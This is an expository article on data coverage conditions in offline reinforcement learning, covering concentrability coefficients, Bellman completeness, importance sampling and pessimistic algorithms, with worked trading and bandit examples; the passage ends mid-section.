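# Data coverage conditions in reinforcement learning and what they guarantee about rare states

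## Learning from data that someone else collected, and what it means to cover a state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that studies how a program can learn to make a sequence of decisions, each of which may change the situation it faces next. Many theorems in the field guarantee a decision rule almost as good as the best one, given enough data. When the data are fixed in advance, these theorems require a data coverage condition, which is an assumption that the data contain enough examples of the situations the decision rule will lead to. Researchers have proposed several such conditions, which differ in what they count as enough. The difference matters most when a situation is rare and mistakes in it are serious. For instance, a trading program may learn from thousands of ordinary days and only a handful of market crashes.

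### States, actions and values

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes a state s, picks an action a and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the position of a self-driving car and the health of a patient as examples of states; the actions would be a direction of travel and a choice of medicine. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the horizon H is the number of steps in it.

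A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Because it varies between episodes, theorists usually judge a policy by its expected return, the average over all possible episodes. They write V_max for the largest possible return and set the smallest to zero. Many papers drop the fixed last step and instead multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Rewards then matter over roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, and this quantity replaces H.

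A value function gives the expected return from a given point onward. V^π(s) starts from state s and follows π. Q^π(s,a) starts from s, takes action a first, whatever π would have done, and follows π after that. The second kind is the more useful for choosing: an agent that knows the Q-function of the best policy only has to take the action with the highest value in each state. Q-functions also satisfy a consistency rule, the Bellman equation:

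Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[Q^π(s′,a′)]

Here r(s,a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that π picks there, and E is the average over the possibilities. Replacing Q^π on the right-hand side with any guess f gives a new guess, the one-step update of f. The gap between f and its update is the Bellman error, which is zero everywhere only for the true value function. Each update multiplies the largest error in the guess by at most γ, so if the environment is known exactly and γ = 0.9, 44 updates remove 99% of the error. Finding the best policy, instead of evaluating a given one, uses the same update with a′ as the best action in s′.

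### Learning without the chance to try things

A learner usually does not know the environment and has to work from samples. In online learning, it collects them itself by acting and observing the results, and it can return to a state it is unsure about. In offline learning, it receives a fixed dataset of n records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and cannot add to it. The policy that produced the records is called the behaviour policy, and its exact form is often unknown.

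Most of the famous successes of reinforcement learning came from simulators, where a bad decision wastes only computing time. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that this is no longer true when patients, students or customers are part of the environment. Accurate simulators of people are hard to build, and an online learner makes its worst decisions early, before it has much data. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, adds the examples of a central bank that cannot experiment with interest rates and a firm that inherits ten years of transaction logs and wants a better pricing rule without new experiments.

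Fixed data are normal in the rest of machine learning. A program that labels photographs, for example, learns from a fixed collection, and a held-out set gives a fair estimate of its error rate because the photographs stay the same whichever program labels them. In reinforcement learning, changing the policy changes which states come up, and these may include states from which the log has few records or none. Rawat describes the learner's value estimates there as extrapolation. The update then compounds the errors because it uses the next action with the highest estimated value, so it tends to select estimates that are too high and pass them back to earlier states.

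### What a guarantee promises

A sample complexity guarantee specifies an accuracy ε, a failure probability δ and a number of samples n. Given at least n samples, the learner outputs, with probability at least 1−δ, a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, traces this format to Leslie Valiant's work on classification. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

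By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent observations, n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) held-out photographs are enough to estimate the photograph labeller's error rate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that makes 738 photographs. Lowering δ to 0.001 roughly doubles the number to 1,521, while just halving ε roughly quadruples it to 2,952. The sample sizes in guarantees for policies usually depend on δ and ε in the same way, multiplied by further factors for the horizon, the number of candidate value functions and the quality of the data's coverage.

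The failure probability δ refers to the draw of the dataset. With δ = 0.05, up to one dataset in twenty may be so unrepresentative that the learned policy misses the accuracy target ε. This does not mean that a learned policy fails in one episode out of twenty. The accuracy ε refers to expected return, which averages over episodes of every kind.

### Occupancy and the density ratio

Importance sampling evaluates a new policy from old data by giving extra weight to logged episodes in which the behaviour policy happened to act as the new one would. It works for short episodes but fails for long ones. Jiang and Xie show this with an environment that has one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin at every step. Over 20 steps, its choices match those of a deterministic policy in about one episode in a million, so nearly every logged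 episode gets a weight of zero and the rare match gets a weight of 2^20, or 1,048,576. The problem itself is trivial, because the learner only needs to learn about the two actions and even a modest log contains plenty of records of each.

Coverage conditions therefore usually count visits to pairs of states and actions and ignore the paths between them. The occupancy of a policy is the share of its steps that it spends on each pair:

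d^π(s,a) = (1/H) · Σ_h Pr(s_h = s, a_h = a under π)

The sum runs over the steps h from 1 to H, and the shares add up to 1 over all pairs. With discounting, the step t steps after the start gets the weight (1−γ)γ^t instead of 1/H. The corresponding quantity for the dataset is the data distribution μ(s,a), the probability that a record drawn at random concerns the pair (s,a). Theorists mostly assume that the n records are independent draws from μ, which is a simplification because in real logs one record leads to the next. μ may come from one behaviour policy or a mixture of many.

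The density ratio d^π(s,a)/μ(s,a) compares how often a policy visits a state-action pair with how often that pair appears in the data. If a policy spends 30% of its steps on a pair that makes up 10% of the data, the ratio is 3. If the policy visits a pair that never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite. A pair that the policy never visits has a ratio of zero, even if it is also missing from the data, because evaluating the policy requires no information about that pair.

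The concentrability coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often the data do. Because both distributions add up to 1, C is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when the data match the policy exactly. Some theorems require a finite C for one good policy, while others require it for every policy in a class, which is a much stronger condition on the data. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use a strict version of the second condition, in which the same C must bound the ratio at every step of every possible policy, with no averaging over steps. In their theorems, the number of samples grows in proportion to C. For learners that collect their own data by exploring, theorists use a related number, the coverability coefficient, which describes the environment instead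 of a dataset.

### A trading day

In a simple trading example, each episode is one trading day with a single decision, so H = 1. The state is either calm or crash, and a crash day has probability 1/2,500, or about once in ten years at 250 trading days a year. At the opening, the trader sees which kind of day it is and then holds a position or cuts it. Holding earns a little on a calm day and loses a great deal in a crash, while cutting gives up the gain and avoids most of the loss. The trader is too small to move the market, so the state is exogenous, meaning that the trader's actions do not affect the chance of a crash. The example is easier for the learner than a real market, where the trader would not know at the opening whether a crash was coming.

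The log comes from a predecessor who chose between the two actions by tossing a fair coin every morning. Calm days have probability 0.9996 and crash days 0.0004, and the coin splits each of these in half. Take the sensible deterministic policy, which holds on calm days and cuts on crash days:

| State and action | Share of the data, μ | Share under the policy, d^π | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
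| Calm, hold | 0.4998 | 0.9996 | 2 |
| Calm, cut | 0.4998 | 0 | 0 |
| Crash, hold | 0.0002 | 0 | 0 |
| Crash, cut | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 2 |

The other three deterministic policies are always hold, always cut, and cut on calm days but hold in a crash. Under each of them, the chosen action in either state has a ratio of 2 and the other action has a ratio of 0. If a state has probability p, the policy visits a state-action pair with probability p · π(a|s), and the data contain that pair with probability p · ½. Dividing the first by the second cancels p and leaves 2π(a|s), which is never more than 2, even for a policy that randomises.

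So C = 2 for each of the four deterministic policies, whether crashes come every other day or once in a million years. No policy has a larger C, and one that randomises in both states has a smaller one, down to 1 for the predecessor's own coin toss. No other log could bring C below 2 for all four deterministic policies, since the data have to be split between two actions in each state. By the usual measure, then, the predecessor left excellent data, and the crash days are as well covered as the calm ones. This leaves open whether the trader can learn from the log what to do in a crash.

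### What the learner can represent

With two states and two actions, a learner can keep a separate estimate for each of the four pairs. Realistic problems have far too many states for that, so the learner picks its estimate from a function class F, such as all linear functions of a few chosen features or all the functions a certain neural network can compute. Coverage does not guarantee that F is a good class, so the theorems also make assumptions about F.

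Realizability is the assumption that F contains the true value function. Suppose the trader's class assigns one number to holding and one to cutting, whatever the kind of day. Holding is better on calm days and worse in a crash, so no function in this class can match the true values. A class with a free number for each of the four pairs of day and action is realizable.

In most of machine learning that would be enough, but many reinforcement learning methods also need Bellman completeness, which means that the one-step update of every function in F must also lie in F. Fitted Q-iteration, the prototype of many practical algorithms, starts from a guess, computes its update on the data, fits a function from F to the result, and repeats. Each round is a regression problem with a new target, so F has to contain all of these targets as well as the final answer. In the trading-day example there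 is no next step, so the update of any guess is the expected reward and the two assumptions coincide.

Realizability can hold without completeness when one state leads to another. Suppose there are two states and a single action. The first state leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, every reward is zero, and γ = 0.9. The true value is zero in both states. F contains the functions that give the first state the value θ and the second 2θ, for any number θ, so realizability holds with θ = 0. If θ starts at 1, the states have values 1 and 2, and the update gives both states 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. No function in F gives both states the same nonzero value, so completeness fails. With equal amounts of data from both states, the least-squares fit is θ = 1.08, which is further from the true value of 0 than the starting θ was. After 100 rounds, θ is about 2,200.

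More data would not help. Better coverage would not help either, because each state already makes up half the data, so no density ratio exceeds 2. Jiang and Xie credit the general result to John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy, who showed in 1996 that such methods can diverge even with infinite data, exact optimisation and a one-dimensional linear class that contains the true value function.

Enlarging the function class does not reliably fix the problem either. In the two-state example, the class that contains only the zero function is complete. Adding the other multiples of θ destroys completeness, and adding all remaining functions on the two states restores it. Chen and Jiang stress that extra functions can break completeness, even though they can never hurt realizability. If a photograph labeller fits badly, a bigger network should offer a best fit that is at least as good. With a value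 function, a bigger network may violate completeness more than the smaller one did.

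## Guarantees when the data cover every policy

Importance sampling needs no function class, so it does not require completeness. It also requires more of the data than any other method, which makes it a useful comparison for the guarantees on value functions.

### Covering whole episodes

At each step of a logged episode, trajectory importance sampling divides the probability of the recorded action under the new policy π by its probability under the behaviour policy π_b. It then multiplies the H ratios together and weights the episode's return by the product. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the expected return of π, as long as π_b sometimes takes every action that π might take. The method works even if the recorded state leaves out something important.

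The cost lies in the product. If the ratio at a single step can reach C_A, the weight of an episode can reach C_A^H. Up to a constant factor, Jiang and Xie bound the error by

V_max · √(C_A^H · log(1/δ) / n)

where n is the number of episodes. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that ε and δ are both 0.05, and that the constant is 1. In the environment with one state and two actions, a fair coin as the behaviour policy gives C_A = 2 for any deterministic policy. The bound then calls for 1.2 million episodes of 10 steps, or 1.26 billion episodes of 20 steps. The growth is harmless only for policies that stay very close to the old one. If π makes no action more than 5% likelier than π_b does, the weights over 20 steps never exceed 2.7.

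Searching for a good policy this way takes just as much data. Suppose a learner picks all its actions uniformly at random and then returns the policy with the best weighted average. According to Li (2025), *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, it needs on the order of |A|^H · log|Π| / ε² episodes, where |A| is the number of actions and |Π| the number of candidate policies.

Covering states is a weaker condition than covering whole episodes. If no episode is more than K times as likely under π as under π_b, the same bound holds for visits to each state-action pair, because the probability of a visit is a sum over the episodes that contain it. The converse fails in the one-state environment. All action sequences pass through the same state, so the state-action density ratio of a deterministic policy stays at 2 however long the episodes are, while the episode ratio reaches about a million at 20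 steps.

### From Bellman errors to the value of a policy

A learner has to work with value functions to use the weaker condition. J(π) is the true expected return of π, and J_f(π) is the estimate from a candidate function f, calculated by averaging f over the starting states and the first actions of π.

The Bellman error at step t compares f at that step with the reward plus γ times f at the next step. If one multiplies the error at step t by γ^t and adds up the errors along an episode, the intermediate values of f cancel in pairs. What remains is f at the start minus the discounted sum of the rewards. Averaged over episodes, this gives

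J_f(π) − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) · E_{d^π}[f − T^π f]

where T^π f is the one-step update of f under π, and the average runs over the occupancy d^π. This is an equality, with no slack in it. The two-state example with a single action and γ = 0.9 confirms it. With θ = 1, f is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, while the update is 1.8 in both, so the Bellman errors are −0.8 and 0.2. An episode that starts in the first state has 10% of its discounted occupancy there and 90% in the second state. The average error is −0.08 + 0.18 = 0.1. Dividing by 1−γ gives 1, which is the distance between the estimate of 1 and the true value of 0.

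The average runs over the states that π visits, but the records come from μ. A change of measure connects the two. For any function g that is never negative,

E_{d^π}[g] ≤ C · E_μ[g]

because d^π(s,a) is at most C · μ(s,a) for every pair. Bellman errors can be negative, so the proof applies the inequality to their squares. The size of an average never exceeds the root of the average square, and therefore

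|J_f(π) − J(π)| ≤ √C/(1−γ) · √(E_μ[(f − T^π f)²])

Coverage enters the proof only here. Without a finite C, a function could fit the log perfectly and still be wrong wherever π goes.

The last factor involves only the data distribution, so it is almost an ordinary regression problem. However, each record contains only one next state, while the update averages over all possible next states. Suppose an action earns no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the action's correct value is 4.5, but the target in each record is either 0 or 9, so even the correct value has a squared error of 20.25 on every record. A learner that minimised this error would favour functions that give the two next states similar values, even if their true values differ.

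The remedy comes from Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*. For each candidate f, the learner also finds the function in the class that best predicts the targets, and subtracts that function's squared error from that of f. The noise appears in both and cancels. The difference is a sound estimate of the squared Bellman error if the class contains the update of f, so this is where the proof uses completeness. The candidate with the smallest estimate then has a root-mean-square Bellman error under μ of the order of V_max · √(log(|F|/δ)/n). Jiang and Xie combine the pieces into the central guarantee:

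|J_f(π) − J(π)| ≲ V_max/(1−γ) · √(C · log(|F|/δ) / n)

The sign ≲ again omits a constant factor. V_max sets the scale of the returns. The factor 1/(1−γ) appears because errors add up over the effective horizon. C is the concentrability coefficient of π, and n is now the number of records instead of episodes. |F| is the number of candidate functions, and the bound depends on its logarithm because the estimates have to be accurate for all candidates at once. For infinite classes, theorists replace |F| with the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class closely.

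If returns lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, C = 2, ε = δ = 0.05, and there are a million candidate functions, the logarithm is 16.8. With a constant of 1, the formula then gives n = 10² × 2 × 16.8 / 0.05², or about 1.34 million records. Worse coverage, with C = 200, raises this to 134 million, whereas a larger function class, with a trillion candidates and C still 2, raises it only to 2.45 million.

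The bound also compares well with importance sampling. For the one-state environment with 20 steps, H replaces 1/(1−γ), and the same calculation gives 5.4 million records, or about 270,000 episodes if we ignore the dependence between records from the same episode. The earlier calculation for importance sampling gave 1.26 billion episodes.

The formula includes neither the number of states nor the probability of the rarest one, so the guarantee for the trading-day log does not depend on how rare crashes are.

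### Why one good policy is not enough for fitted Q-iteration

So far π has been fixed in advance. A learner that searches for a good policy picks the one with the highest estimate, and it can pick a policy because that policy's estimate is too high. All the estimates have to be accurate to rule this out. The guarantee for the search therefore contains the largest C of any policy in the class, and log(|F||Π|/δ) in place of log(|F|/δ).

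Fitted Q-iteration does not keep a list of policies. It ends with a function f and outputs the greedy policy π_f, which takes the action with the highest value of f in each state. The problem returns in another form. If T f is the update that uses the best next action, and π* is the optimal policy, then

J(π*) − J(π_f) ≤ 1/(1−γ) · (E_{d^π*}[T f − f] + E_{d^π_f}[f − T f])

The loss is large if f is too low along the path of the best policy or too high along the path of the learner's chosen policy, π_f. It is reasonable to require data about the best policy, but π_f depends on f, which depends on the random draw of the dataset, so nobody can say beforehand which states π_f will visit. Theorists therefore require coverage for every policy that is greedy for some function in F, a condition that does not depend on the draw.

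The repeated fitting adds to the demand. An error from an early round passes through the greedy policies of all the later rounds, so the proof involves distributions that arise when a different policy acts at every step. This is why Chen and Jiang let the policies in their definition of C change from step to step. Their theorem for fitted Q-iteration bounds the loss by ε · V_max if n is of the order of

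C · ln(|F|/δ) / (ε² (1−γ)⁴)

With the same figures, this comes to 134 million records instead of 1.34 million, because (1−γ) is raised to the fourth power instead of the second.

All-policy coverage can fail for reasons unrelated to the problem's difficulty. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) illustrates this with a choice between two actions, where the behaviour policy nearly always takes the good one. If it does so 99.9% of the time, the data are nearly ideal for learning that this action is good. The coefficient is 1.001 for the policy that takes the good action and 1,000 for the policy that takes the bad one, and the theorem's guarantee depends on the larger number. Pessimistic algorithms, which choose the policy with the highest lower bound on its value, avoid this dependence.

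### How the condition developed

Early analyses of approximate dynamic programming assumed that the error in each round was at most e in every state, so they needed no coverage coefficient. They concluded that the final policy lost at most 2γ/(1−γ)² · e, which is 180e for γ = 0.9. Regression on sampled data does not guarantee such a bound on the error in every state, because it controls only the average error, and the fit may be poor in a few states. In 2003 Rémi Munos showed how to bound the final policy's loss using average errors instead, under a condition that limits how far the dynamics can concentrate probability on states that are rare in the data.

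Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, studied two forms of the condition for a learner that can query a simulator from any state. The strict form, which goes back to Munos (2003), requires that no action in any state lead to a next state with more than C times that next state's probability under μ. This is easier to satisfy in noisier environments. In a continuous state space, it rules out deterministic transitions, since these put all their probability on one point. They remark that this could matter in financial applications. For example, a trader's holdings are determined by yesterday's holdings and today's orders.

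The milder form looks at where any sequence of policies can lead after m steps. Let c(m) be the largest density ratio that is possible at that point. The coefficient is then

(1−γ)² · Σ_m m · γ^(m−1) · c(m)

which is a weighted average of the c(m), since the weights add up to 1. It stays finite if c(m) grows more slowly than discounting shrinks the weights. For γ = 0.9 and c(m) = 1.05^m the coefficient is about 3.5, but for c(m) = 2^m it is infinite. Deterministic systems can satisfy the milder condition, although they often do not. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) calls the possibility of an infinite coefficient in such systems a severe limitation.

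Coverage is much less of a concern in optimal stopping problems, which Munos and Szepesvári also discuss. In these problems, the decision maker only chooses when to stop, for instance when to exercise an option, and this choice doesn't affect the market. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 2001 that, if the learner samples full market histories, the limiting error depends only on how well the function class approximates the optimal value function. The market is an exogenous state, as in the trading-day example, so the histories contain market states in the right proportions for every policy.

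Real logs usually come from one long run of one behaviour policy. Antos and colleagues proved the first finite-sample guarantee for learning a policy from such a run in a continuous state space. They assumed that the behaviour policy takes every action with at least a fixed minimum probability, and that the dependence between past and future states decays exponentially fast as the time between them grows. If the dependence decays more slowly, their error bound may shrink only with the logarithm of the number of records, n. This is a concern for market data, where calm and turbulent periods can last for years. Even with exponential decay, the bound falls as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. They suspected that this rate was an artefact of the proof.

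In 2007, Munos gave examples of environments with few states where the coefficient stays moderate. Amir-massoud Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos sharpened the analysis of error propagation in 2010, and *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) adapted their technique to an algorithm that learns policies by classification. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) cites about a dozen analyses that rely on such coefficients.

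In 2019, Chen and Jiang instead simplified the definition to a plain maximum. They point out that the refined versions often make the bound depend on the random data and the starting guess, so one cannot compute it in advance. For finite classes that satisfy realizability and completeness, they proved that the error shrinks at the faster rate of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as much data.

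### Stronger and weaker coefficients

The proof of the central guarantee uses the maximum density ratio in only one step, which compares Bellman errors under d^π with those under μ. Any other quantity that allows this comparison can replace the ratio. In the table, φ(s,a) is a feature vector, and u·φ is a linear function of the features. A smaller coefficient means a weaker requirement on the data.

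| Coefficient | Definition | Relation to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Pushforward | Largest P(s′ given s,a) / μ(s′) over all transitions | At least the maximum ratio over states, after the first step |
| Maximum ratio | Largest d^π(s,a) / μ(s,a) | At least every coefficient below |
| Second moment | E_μ[(d^π/μ)²] | At most the maximum ratio |
| Squared Bellman error | Largest E_{d^π}[(f − T^π f)²] / E_μ[(f − T^π f)²] over f in F | At most the maximum ratio; in no fixed order with the second moment |
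| Feature covariance | Largest E_{d^π}[(u·φ)²] / E_μ[(u·φ)²] over u | At least the squared Bellman error version, if F is linear and complete |
| Mean feature | Largest (E_{d^π}[u·φ])² / E_μ[(u·φ)²] over u | At most the feature covariance and the second moment |

The pushforward coefficient is computed from single transitions, regardless of how often a policy makes them. Li notes that it can be arbitrarily larger than the maximum ratio. Suppose, for example, that crash days still make up 0.0004 of all days, but one in five is followed by another crash. The transition from crash to crash then has a ratio of 0.2/0.0004 = 500. The trader cannot influence the market, so every policy still meets crashes at the same overall rate as the data, and the maximum ratio over states is 1. Some proofs need a strong condition of this type. In *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020),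 the learner groups states together, and errors spread through the dynamics of the resulting simplified environment. Conditions on visits in the real environment do not limit that spread.

The coverage coefficient also depends on whether one averages the occupancy over time before taking the ratio. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (2014) separates the two cases with a chain of states in which the best policy always moves from state i to state i+1. If the data match the policy's discounted occupancy exactly, the averaged coefficient is 1. But at step 50 the policy is certain to be in state 50, which makes up only about one record in 1,940 when γ = 0.9. The per-step ratios grow so fast along the chain that their discounted sum is infinite. Jiang and Xie's proof for a fixed policy requires only the averaged version, but the usual proofs for fitted Q-iteration require coverage at each step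 separately.

The second moment is the density ratio averaged over the policy's own visits, so a large ratio adds little to it if the policy rarely visits that pair. Suppose a policy spends 1% of its steps on a pair that makes up 0.01% of the data, and the rest on a pair that makes up the other 99.99%. The maximum ratio is 100, but the second moment is only 1.98. The second moment is the better measure for estimating the expected return, since the neglected pair has little influence on that average, though it is a poor guide to the accuracy of f at the neglected pair. *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage conditions* (Liu, Viano and Cevher, 2023) extends the idea to averages of other powers of the ratio.

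The remaining versions take account of the function class. If the Bellman errors are linear in some features, data on some states and actions can reveal errors on others. Suppose the only feature is the size of a trader's position. The log contains positions of 1 and 2 in equal numbers, and the new policy always takes a position of 3. The density ratio is infinite because the log has no positions of 3. But the average squared feature is 9 under the policy and 2.5 under the data, so the feature covariance coefficient is 9/2.5 = 3.6.

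The mean feature can be smaller still. If the policy is long 3 units half the time and short 3 units the other half, the mean feature is zero, and so is the coefficient. An error in the slope makes the long positions look too good and the short ones too bad by the same amount, so the estimate of the expected return is still correct. Jiang and Xie warn that this version guarantees only that estimate. Getting f right across the pairs that a policy visits requires coverage of the squared Bellman error type.

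These gains depend on the assumption about the features. If losses grow more than proportionally with the position, the 3.6 is meaningless, and the problem may not be visible in a log of small positions.

A related assumption, which Liu and colleagues describe as feature coverage, does not depend on the policy. It requires that the data vary by at least some minimum amount in every direction of the feature space. With a separate feature for each state-action pair, that minimum is the probability of the rarest pair in the data. For the trading-day log it is 0.0002, so the corresponding coefficient is 1/0.0002 = 5,000, compared with a maximum ratio of 2. The guarantee therefore reflects how rare crashes are. Theorists mostly regard this as a drawback, because the coefficient necessarily grows with the number of states and actions, but for someone who cares about crash days it is more informative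 than the maximum ratio.

### Trees and low-rank environments

In some environments no dataset can cover every policy well. One example is a deterministic tree in which each of |A| actions leads to a different branch at every step. An episode of H steps can end in any of |A|^H state-action pairs, and for each pair some policy reaches it with certainty. Any data distribution gives at least one of these pairs a probability of at most 1/|A|^H, so the concentrability coefficient is at least |A|^H. With two actions and 20 steps, that is 1,048,576, the same number as in importance sampling. The numbers match because each state in a tree records the entire path to it, so covering states means covering episodes.

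Chen and Jiang use the tree to show that the large sample requirement is unavoidable. Every final choice gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one that does so with probability 1/2 + ε. To find the exception, a learner needs on the order of |A|^H · ln(1/δ)/ε² samples, even if it can choose its own data. The function class does not cause the difficulty, because it satisfies realizability and completeness and is small. With two actions and 20 steps, ln|F| is about 14. So a bound on C restricts the environment as well as the dataset.

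If the data are an equal mixture of the visits of all |Π| policies in the class, no policy in the class can have a ratio above |Π|, so a smaller class gives a tighter limit. If the data are instead spread evenly over all state-action pairs, no ratio can exceed the number of pairs. Neither limit is very useful when the state space and policy class are large, and a small C then has to come from the structure of the environment.

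Low-rank environments have such a structure. Their transition probabilities factor as P(s′ given s,a) = φ(s,a)·ψ(s′), where φ and ψ are vectors of length d. The distribution of the next state is therefore a combination of the same d functions under every policy. This means there are d policies whose state distributions can be combined, with weights between −1 and 1, to give the state distribution of any other policy. An equal mixture of these d distributions covers every policy with a ratio of at most d over states. If the data also choose actions uniformly, the ratio over state-action pairs is at most |A|d. For d = 10 and two actions, this bound is 20, regardless of the number of states.

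Chen and Jiang give a similar result for environments where a few hidden states produce a huge variety of observations, such as a maze that the agent sees through a camera. If the maze has 100 positions and the agent has four actions, some data distribution achieves C = 400, no matter how many images the camera can produce.

Both results show that a good data distribution exists, but whether a particular log resembles it depends on the policy that collected the log. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) points to environments with two actions, left and right. If the behaviour policy goes left with at least a fixed probability in every state, evaluating a policy that always goes right can take a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the horizon. For example, in a corridor where a single step left ends the episode, a behaviour policy that goes left 10% of the time completes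 50 steps in about one episode in 194, and 100 steps in about one in 38,000.

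## Guarantees when the data cover one good policy

Logs of competent people's decisions contain few bad ones, so they seldom cover every policy. A learner could need much less coverage if it only had to match one policy that the data cover well. Single-policy coverage requires a bounded density ratio for only one comparison policy, usually the optimal one. The other candidates may have no coverage at all, so the learner needs a rule that stops it from choosing one whose estimated value is too high by chance.

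### A lucky record in a bandit

A bandit is a problem with one state and one decision, in which each action, or arm, gives a random reward. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the average reward is 1 for arm 1 and 0 for arm 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the log has 999 records of arm 1 and one of arm 2. As in the earlier choice between two actions, the density ratios are 1.001 for arm 1 and 1,000 for arm 2.

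The average for arm 1 will be very close to 1. The average for arm 2 is a single record, which exceeds the average for arm 1 in about one dataset in six. A learner that picks the higher average then picks the wrong arm. As long as there is only one record of arm 2, the expected loss stays above 0.075 however many records of arm 1 are added.

A lower confidence bound algorithm subtracts a penalty from each average before comparing them. With |A| arms and N_a records of arm a, the penalty is

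b(a) = √(2 · ln(4|A|/δ) / N_a)

The table shows the calculation for δ = 0.05 and a dataset in which arm 2 looks better by luck.

| Arm | Records | Average reward | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.40 | 3.19 | −1.79 |

The learner now picks arm 1 unless arm 2's single record is above about 4.1, which happens in roughly one dataset in 45,000.

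This is pessimism in its simplest form. Steier contrasts it with online learning, where algorithms add a bonus for uncertainty so that the agent tries unfamiliar actions and learns their rewards. An offline learner cannot try them, so its algorithm penalizes uncertainty instead.

### Why only one penalty matters

Let R(a) be the true average reward of arm a and L(a) its lower bound. The learner picks the arm â with the highest lower bound, and c is any arm we want to compare it with. With probability at least 1−δ, every observed average is within its penalty of the truth. In that case:

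1. R(c) − R(â) ≤ R(c) − L(â), because L(â) is at most R(â).
2. R(c) − L(â) ≤ R(c) − L(c), because no arm has a higher lower bound than â.
3. R(c) − L(c) ≤ 2b(c), because the observed average of c is at most b(c) below R(c), and L(c) is another b(c) below that.

The loss is therefore at most twice the penalty of the comparison arm, regardless of how uncertain the estimates for the other arms are. In the example, the loss relative to arm 1 is at most 0.20. Adding a thousand arms with one record each would raise the penalty of arm 1 only from 0.10 to 0.15, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the number of arms.

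The same argument shows that a pessimistic learner can miss a better arm. If arm 2 had a true mean reward of 3, the learner would still usually pick arm 1, whose mean reward is 2 lower. This is consistent with the proof, which only bounds the loss by twice arm 2's penalty, or 6.4.

The comparison arm has about n/C records, so the loss is at most of the order of √(C · ln(|A|/δ)/n). Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) proved this guarantee in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. They also proved that when C is at least 2, no learner can do better than order √(C/n) in the worst case. When C is below 2, the best arm makes up more than half of the records, so a learner can ignore the rewards and copy the most frequent choice, and its expected loss shrinks exponentially with n. Copying fails completely once C exceeds 2, and no single setting of the penalty is optimal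 both above and below that value.

With S states and still only one decision, as in the trading-day example, they obtain an expected loss of the order of

√(S(C−1)/n) + S/n

up to logarithms. The second term accounts for states in which the log never contains the best action. Since the probability of a crash does not appear in the formula, the guarantee applies even to a log without any crashes, because such a rare state has little effect on the expected return.

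### Penalties for every state and action

In problems with several steps, the learner could in principle calculate an error bound for each policy and subtract it from that policy's estimated return. The central guarantee for a fixed policy supplies such a bound, but the bound includes the policy's own C, which depends on which states the policy would reach, and the learner does not know which states those are.

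Jin, Yang and Wang's *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) introduced pessimistic value iteration, which avoids the problem by putting the penalty inside each update. In every round, the learner fits the one-step update by regression, as in fitted Q-iteration, then subtracts a penalty b(s,a) from the fitted value of each state-action pair and uses the reduced values in the next round. The penalty must be large enough that, with high probability, the true update is within b(s,a) of the fitted value at every pair.

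If it is, the final values never exceed the true values of the learner's own policy. Estimates that are too high along the learner's own path were the reason why fitted Q-iteration needed all-policy coverage, and their contribution to the loss is now at most zero. For any comparison policy π_c and the learner's policy π̂, this leaves

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 · Σ_t γ^t · E[b(s_t,a_t) under π_c]

apart from a small error that vanishes with more rounds. It is the bandit result again, with the penalties added up along the path of the comparison policy.

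Penalties that are valid at every state-action pair are hard to construct outside linear regression. In linear regression with a single feature φ, the penalty is proportional to |φ(s,a)|/√(nm), where m is the average squared feature in the log. In the earlier example, the log has equal numbers of positions 1 and 2, so m is 2.5. The penalty is then 0.63/√n at position 1 and 1.90/√n at position 3, times a constant that depends on the horizon and the number of features.

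The method also requires a stronger condition than Bellman completeness. The class F must contain the Bellman update of every function, including those outside F, because subtracting the penalty can take a function out of F. Jiang and Xie show that a linear class can satisfy this condition only if the environment is low-rank and the learner knows its features.

### Sets of functions that fit the data

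Pointwise penalties can also be too cautious when combined. The earlier example policy is long 3 units half the time and short 3 units the other half, and its reward is the position times an unknown slope. The penalties lower the estimated reward for both positions, as if the slope were overestimated for the long position and underestimated for the short one, but a single estimate can't be both too high and too low.

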